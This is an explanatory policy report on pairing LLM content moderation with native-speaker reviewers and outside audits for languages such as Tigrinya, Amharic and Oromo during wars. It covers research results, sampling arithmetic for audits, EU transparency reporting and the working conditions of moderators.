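Companies are legally required to report their moderation accuracy for 24 languages, including Maltese, which has about half a million speakers. The requirement does not cover Amharic, which has 78 million speakers, or Arabic, Burmese or Tigrinya.

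## Pairing models with people and auditing them

A company that moderates Tigrinya content with an LLM still needs Tigrinya speakers. The part of the work it gives to the model determines how many it needs and how quickly it needs more when a war starts.

### Who decides

| Arrangement | Work for native speakers | When a war starts |
|---|---|---|
| The model filters and people decide | Read every flagged post | The company needs several times as many readers within days |
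| The model decides and people check a sample | Read a few hundred decisions at a time and hear appeals | The same staff can carry on, but new errors spread between checks |
| The model explains the post to a reviewer who lacks the language | Write and update background notes | The company can move reviewers over from other languages if the notes are current |

#### The model filters and people decide

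*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* recommends pairing models with human reviewers because moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. It estimates that preventing 80% of early engagement with hateful German tweets would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under German law at the time. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, because people write more in Arabic and software detects Arabic hate less well.

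The number of readers has to grow with the number of flags. In the invented surge, it rose from 690 to 4,530. A company that can't find enough readers must either let flagged posts wait or let the model decide, so in a war this arrangement tends to turn into the next one.

Choosing more carefully which cases to send to people can help a small team moderate more content. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when an LLM's verdict is wrong. It uses the LLM's probabilities, its stated confidence, and two extra answers the LLM can give: that the evidence is insufficient or that the rule doesn't cover the case. On about 900 English test items judged by GPT-4o mini, it sent 148 to people, compared with 331 for the lowest-cost simple method, and reduced the estimated cost of mistakes and reviews by 71%. On videos in 12 languages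 the gains were smaller, and almost zero for several LLMs. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a moderation vendor.

The method needs hundreds of labelled examples, and its savings depend on the cost assigned to a mistake. Bachar and colleagues based that cost on lost customers and set the cost of a review at about 64% of it, so a review is worth paying for only if the model is at least 64% likely to be wrong. If avoiding a missed call to violence is worth 100 times the cost of a review, people should read every post on which the model has more than a 1% chance of missing one. In a language the model handles badly, that could be most posts.

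#### The model decides and people check a sample

Meta's plans for some types of content come close to this. The staffing is cheap because the sample size doesn't depend on the volume of posts. If three people each read the same 400 randomly chosen removals, they can measure the share that were wrongful to within 5 percentage points. At 100 posts an hour, that takes 12 hours of work in total, whether the company removed 10,000 posts or a million.

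During a war, the checks have to be daily because a model can start misreading a new phrase overnight. If the phrase accounts for 1% of removals, a sample of 100 removals has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 400 has a 2% chance. Reviewers also can't learn about the posts the model missed from a sample of removals.

Reddit's volunteer moderators can have to correct many automatic decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political communities. About one action in seven concerned a disputed post or comment. In disputes where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the bot had removed the content and a person had restored it 93% of the time. The bots were mostly crude, and one deleted a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics looked for "tren".

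An LLM would avoid that mistake, but it may not do well on harder cases. The best of six LLMs scored a macro F1 of about 0.51 on cases that human moderators had disagreed on, roughly the score of random guessing, and only 0.61 on cases that people had settled without dispute.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward", so moderation will always need people to deliberate, hear appeals and interpret a community's values. Background notes partly address that objection if staff keep them current.

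#### The model prepares the case for a reviewer

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM decides easy cases and, for hard ones, gives a human reviewer reasons and points to the relevant part of the rules. This saves time for reviewers who read Tigrinya, but those who don't would have to rely on the LLM's notes in place of knowing the language. If that worked, a company could put hundreds of extra reviewers on Tigrinya posts within a day, which no other arrangement allows.

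### A test with Korean comments

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested whether background notes can make up for not knowing the language. They first asked two graduate students, one Indonesian and one German, whether 16 translated Korean comments were offensive. The students got 56% right. Both marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive, although Koreans widely condemn the people who served Japan's colonial government.

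The team then built a system with three steps. GPT-4o picks out phrases that need explaining, searches the web and writes a neutral note. Three copies of GPT-4o judge the comment using the note. If all three agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, three people who don't speak Korean read the translation and the note, and the majority decides.

The team tested the system on 171 comments chosen because they required cultural knowledge. The reviewers were three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany. The system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. It sent 28 comments to the students, which cut human work by 83.6%.

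Most of the gain seems to have come from the notes. The system got about 12 more comments right than GPT-4o alone, and about nine of those were among the 143 that no person read. Students read the other 28 and got 21 right, while GPT-4o alone would have got about 19, according to the main results. The paper's text reports only 43% for GPT-4o on those 28, but that was the score of one of the three copies. In a separate test on 12 comments, the notes raised people's accuracy from 22% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 67% to 92%.

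Copies of one model share the same gaps, so they can agree on a wrong verdict. The three copies were wrong on 31 of the 143 comments they agreed about, and these made up most of the system's 38 mistakes. Korean labellers had been unanimous about 14 of the 31, so those 14 weren't especially ambiguous.

These results probably don't carry over to Tigrinya or Oromo. There is a lot of Korean text online, and GPT-4o handles Korean fairly well, but it missed 92% of the hateful Oromo comments on the Ethiopian videos. Three copies would probably all label most of those comments harmless, so no person would see them. The notes also depend on a web search, which works for a Korean comedy show but may find nothing, or only one side's propaganda, about a nickname that soldiers invented last week.

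The division between explaining a post and judging it is the part most worth keeping. One Tigrinya speaker could write a note explaining a new insult, and fifty reviewers who don't speak Tigrinya could use it the same evening. Nobody seems to have tested this with a language spoken in a war zone.

### Measures that need less certainty

Slowing a post's spread takes less certainty than deleting it, and some other measures don't require the company to judge the post at all.

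Limits on forwarding work in every language because they don't require reading the messages. WhatsApp began limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to in 2018, after rumours on the app contributed to mob killings in India. In April 2020 it restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and said the number of such messages fell by 70%.

A forwarding limit can stop a rumour from spreading. Suppose one in ten people who receive a rumour forwards it, each to 15 others. Every round then reaches 1.5 times as many people as the one before, so after ten rounds it reaches about 58 times as many as at the start. If each person can forward it to only five others, every round is half the size of the last and the rumour dies out. A limit like this might have slowed the chain messages that warned Buddhists and Muslims in Myanmar of each other's attacks,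 but it would also slow true warnings about which road is safe.

Recommending a post less requires some judgment, but a company can restore its reach once a person has read it. It is hard to check whether platforms reduce the reach of dangerous posts. Twitter's policy listed reduced visibility as a penalty for hate, yet *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found no sign that violent hate got less engagement than comparable tweets. The data included no view counts and covered only the first ten minutes, so Twitter may have acted later. Authors often don't know that a platform has limited their posts, which makes the decision hard to appeal.

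Warning labels suit unverified claims. A label saying that nobody could confirm the Raya Kobo post would have kept its warning available to people in danger, though it might not have calmed the commenters who wanted revenge. A label on a post giving Meareg Amare's address would not have protected him, because the people who threatened him would still have read the address.

Some trusted partners waited months for replies, and faster channels for local organisations are probably the cheapest improvement. A company could stop recommending any post that a trusted partner reports from a war zone until a native speaker has read it. If the partner is wrong, a harmless post loses some of its reach for a day. Partners can take sides, so the company should track how often reviewers uphold each partner's reports.

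### How an outsider could test the claims

To test a claim that a platform catches most hate speech in Amharic, an outside body needs posts that the company didn't select, native speakers to label them, and a record of what the platform did with each one.

#### How many posts

If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 140 hateful posts. If the platform caught about half of them, the margin of error for its recall is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 140), or about 8 points. Recall is then probably between 42% and 58%, an estimate precise enough to identify a system that catches only 10%. The auditor could also use the 19,860 harmless posts to estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within 0.3 points.

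Incitement is much rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the same sample of 20,000 posts would contain two examples, and measuring recall to within 8 points would take 1.4 million posts. If three people each read every post at 100 posts an hour, the smaller sample takes 600 hours of work and the larger one 42,000 hours, or about 21 people working for a year.

Small labelling errors can badly distort an audit's results. If labellers wrongly call 0.5% of the harmless posts hateful, they add 99 false examples to the 140 real ones. The platform then seems to have missed 99 posts that it was right to leave up, and a true recall of 50% looks like 29%. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that any of them had called hateful. The team also hid four known violations in each batch of 2,500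 and made labellers redo the batch if they missed one.

#### Looking where violations are likely

An auditor can find more incitement by oversampling posts that are likely to contain it, but this can overstate the platform's recall. Suppose a million posts include 100 calls to violence, of which the platform caught 50. The auditor runs its own model on all the posts and has people read the 10,000 that score highest, which contain 60 of the calls. The platform caught 45 of these 60 but only five of the other 40, because calls that are easy for one model to detect tend to be easy for another. If the auditor measured recall only on the posts people read, it would report 75% instead of 50%.

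Auditors can correct this by also reading a random 10,000 of the remaining 990,000 posts and counting each call to violence in that sample as 99. This gives about the right totals on average, but the result of any one audit can be far off. There is a two-in-three chance that the sample contains none of the 40 calls to violence in those 990,000 posts, which leaves the estimate at 75%. If it contains one that the platform missed, the estimate drops to 28%.

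Auditors can reduce the bias by searching in several unrelated ways, for example with keywords from local organisations, user reports and posts from districts with fighting. The Twitter team added 15,000 tweets per language, chosen in proportion to the reactions they got. This measures well how much hate people see, but not how dangerous it is.

#### Getting hold of the posts

The Twitter study used a copy of every public tweet from one day to check which ones were still online five months later. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up. They were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than harmless ones, and violent hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets. Even with this data, the researchers couldn't always tell whether Twitter had removed a tweet or the user had deleted it. Researchers have since lost much of their access, so a similar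 audit would now need the company's cooperation or a legal order.

Outsiders can audit a filter without the company's help by sending it test messages. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used bots to send hateful messages through AutoMod, the automatic filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, which flagged 22% of them at its strictest setting. This method measures the filter's recall on the chosen messages, but not how the platform handles user reports or appeals. Publishing test threats during a war would also be reckless. A company could instead let auditors privately submit posts to the moderation system it actually uses. The Oversight Board, which is already studying LLM moderation, would be an obvious choice to run these tests if it could publish the results.

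### Reporting by language

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms to publish their figures for EU languages at least every six months. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) says they must also describe moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support. The first reports in a common machine-readable format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The common format makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

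Companies could add languages to their filings without much difficulty. Twitter's 2023 filing gave moderator numbers for Arabic, although Arabic isn't an official EU language. The accuracy figures are less useful than the staff numbers because a company can base its accuracy figures on removals that users successfully appealed, which excludes all the harmful posts it failed to remove.

Reporting doesn't guarantee better moderation. Germany had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech, but Twitter was no more likely to remove hateful tweets in German than in other languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* suggests this may be because German fines had punished faults in reporting and procedure rather than failures to remove posts.

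No single body is well placed to demand the same figures for Amharic or Burmese. Ethiopia's government could pass such a law, but it is a party to the war. The EU might ask about Tigrinya and Arabic because many people in Europe write in them, though its powers concern the service platforms offer in Europe. Kenya's High Court may have the best opportunity. If the petitioners in the Meareg case win, the court could order Meta to publish staffing and accuracy figures for the languages it moderates from Kenya or for Ethiopia.

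Funders could pay for an audit without any new law. Britain's foreign ministry, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation funded the Twitter study, whose labellers earned between $5 and $24 an hour. At those wages, labelling 20,000 Tigrinya posts would cost between $3,000 and $14,400. Getting the posts would be much harder than paying to label them.

### The reviewers

Every arrangement here depends on people who speak the language, but Elswah and colleagues found that moderators working in languages other than English were often overworked and underpaid, with little psychological support. They point to a better approach at JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that assigns moderators content in their native language. Its users are satisfied, but nobody knows whether the approach would work for a company of Meta's size.

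In the Nairobi moderators' lawsuit, more than 140 people had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in December 2024. Court documents also alleged that Ethiopian rebels had threatened moderators who removed their posts, and that the contractor, Sama, at first dismissed the threats. Reviewers who know a conflict well enough to judge posts about it often have relatives within reach of the people whose posts they delete.

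LLMs could spare many people moderation work, which is a strong argument for using them. But the few reviewers who remain may have a harder job. If one in 18 posts in a queue is hateful, a reviewer who reads 800 posts a day sees about 44 hateful ones. If a better model filters out enough harmless posts that half the queue is hateful, she sees 400 a day at the same pace.

Cutting contractors also reduces the supply of trained native speakers. Meta ended its contract with a Barcelona moderation company, which laid off 2,062 people in 2025. Its moderators worked in six languages, including Hebrew, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Other contractors may have taken over the Hebrew work. Pay depended on the language a moderator worked in, and a union's lawsuit says more than half of those laid off had already taken legal action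 over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The union calls the layoffs retaliation, but Meta and the contractor told the court the reasons were economic.

Meta has also cut its own staff. Dupré reports that one employee tried to raise a problem with particular teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

Companies can't rebuild this expertise in the first week of a war, but keeping some of it in reserve would be cheap. Forty Tigrinya speakers paid $20 an hour for one day a month would cost about $77,000 a year. Each month they could label more than 10,000 random posts, with three people reading each, enough for an audit sample of 20,000 in two months. When fighting began, the company could call on 40 people who already knew its rules. They couldn't read every flagged post in a surge, but from the first day they could check samples of the model's decisions, write notes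 on new insults and hear appeals.
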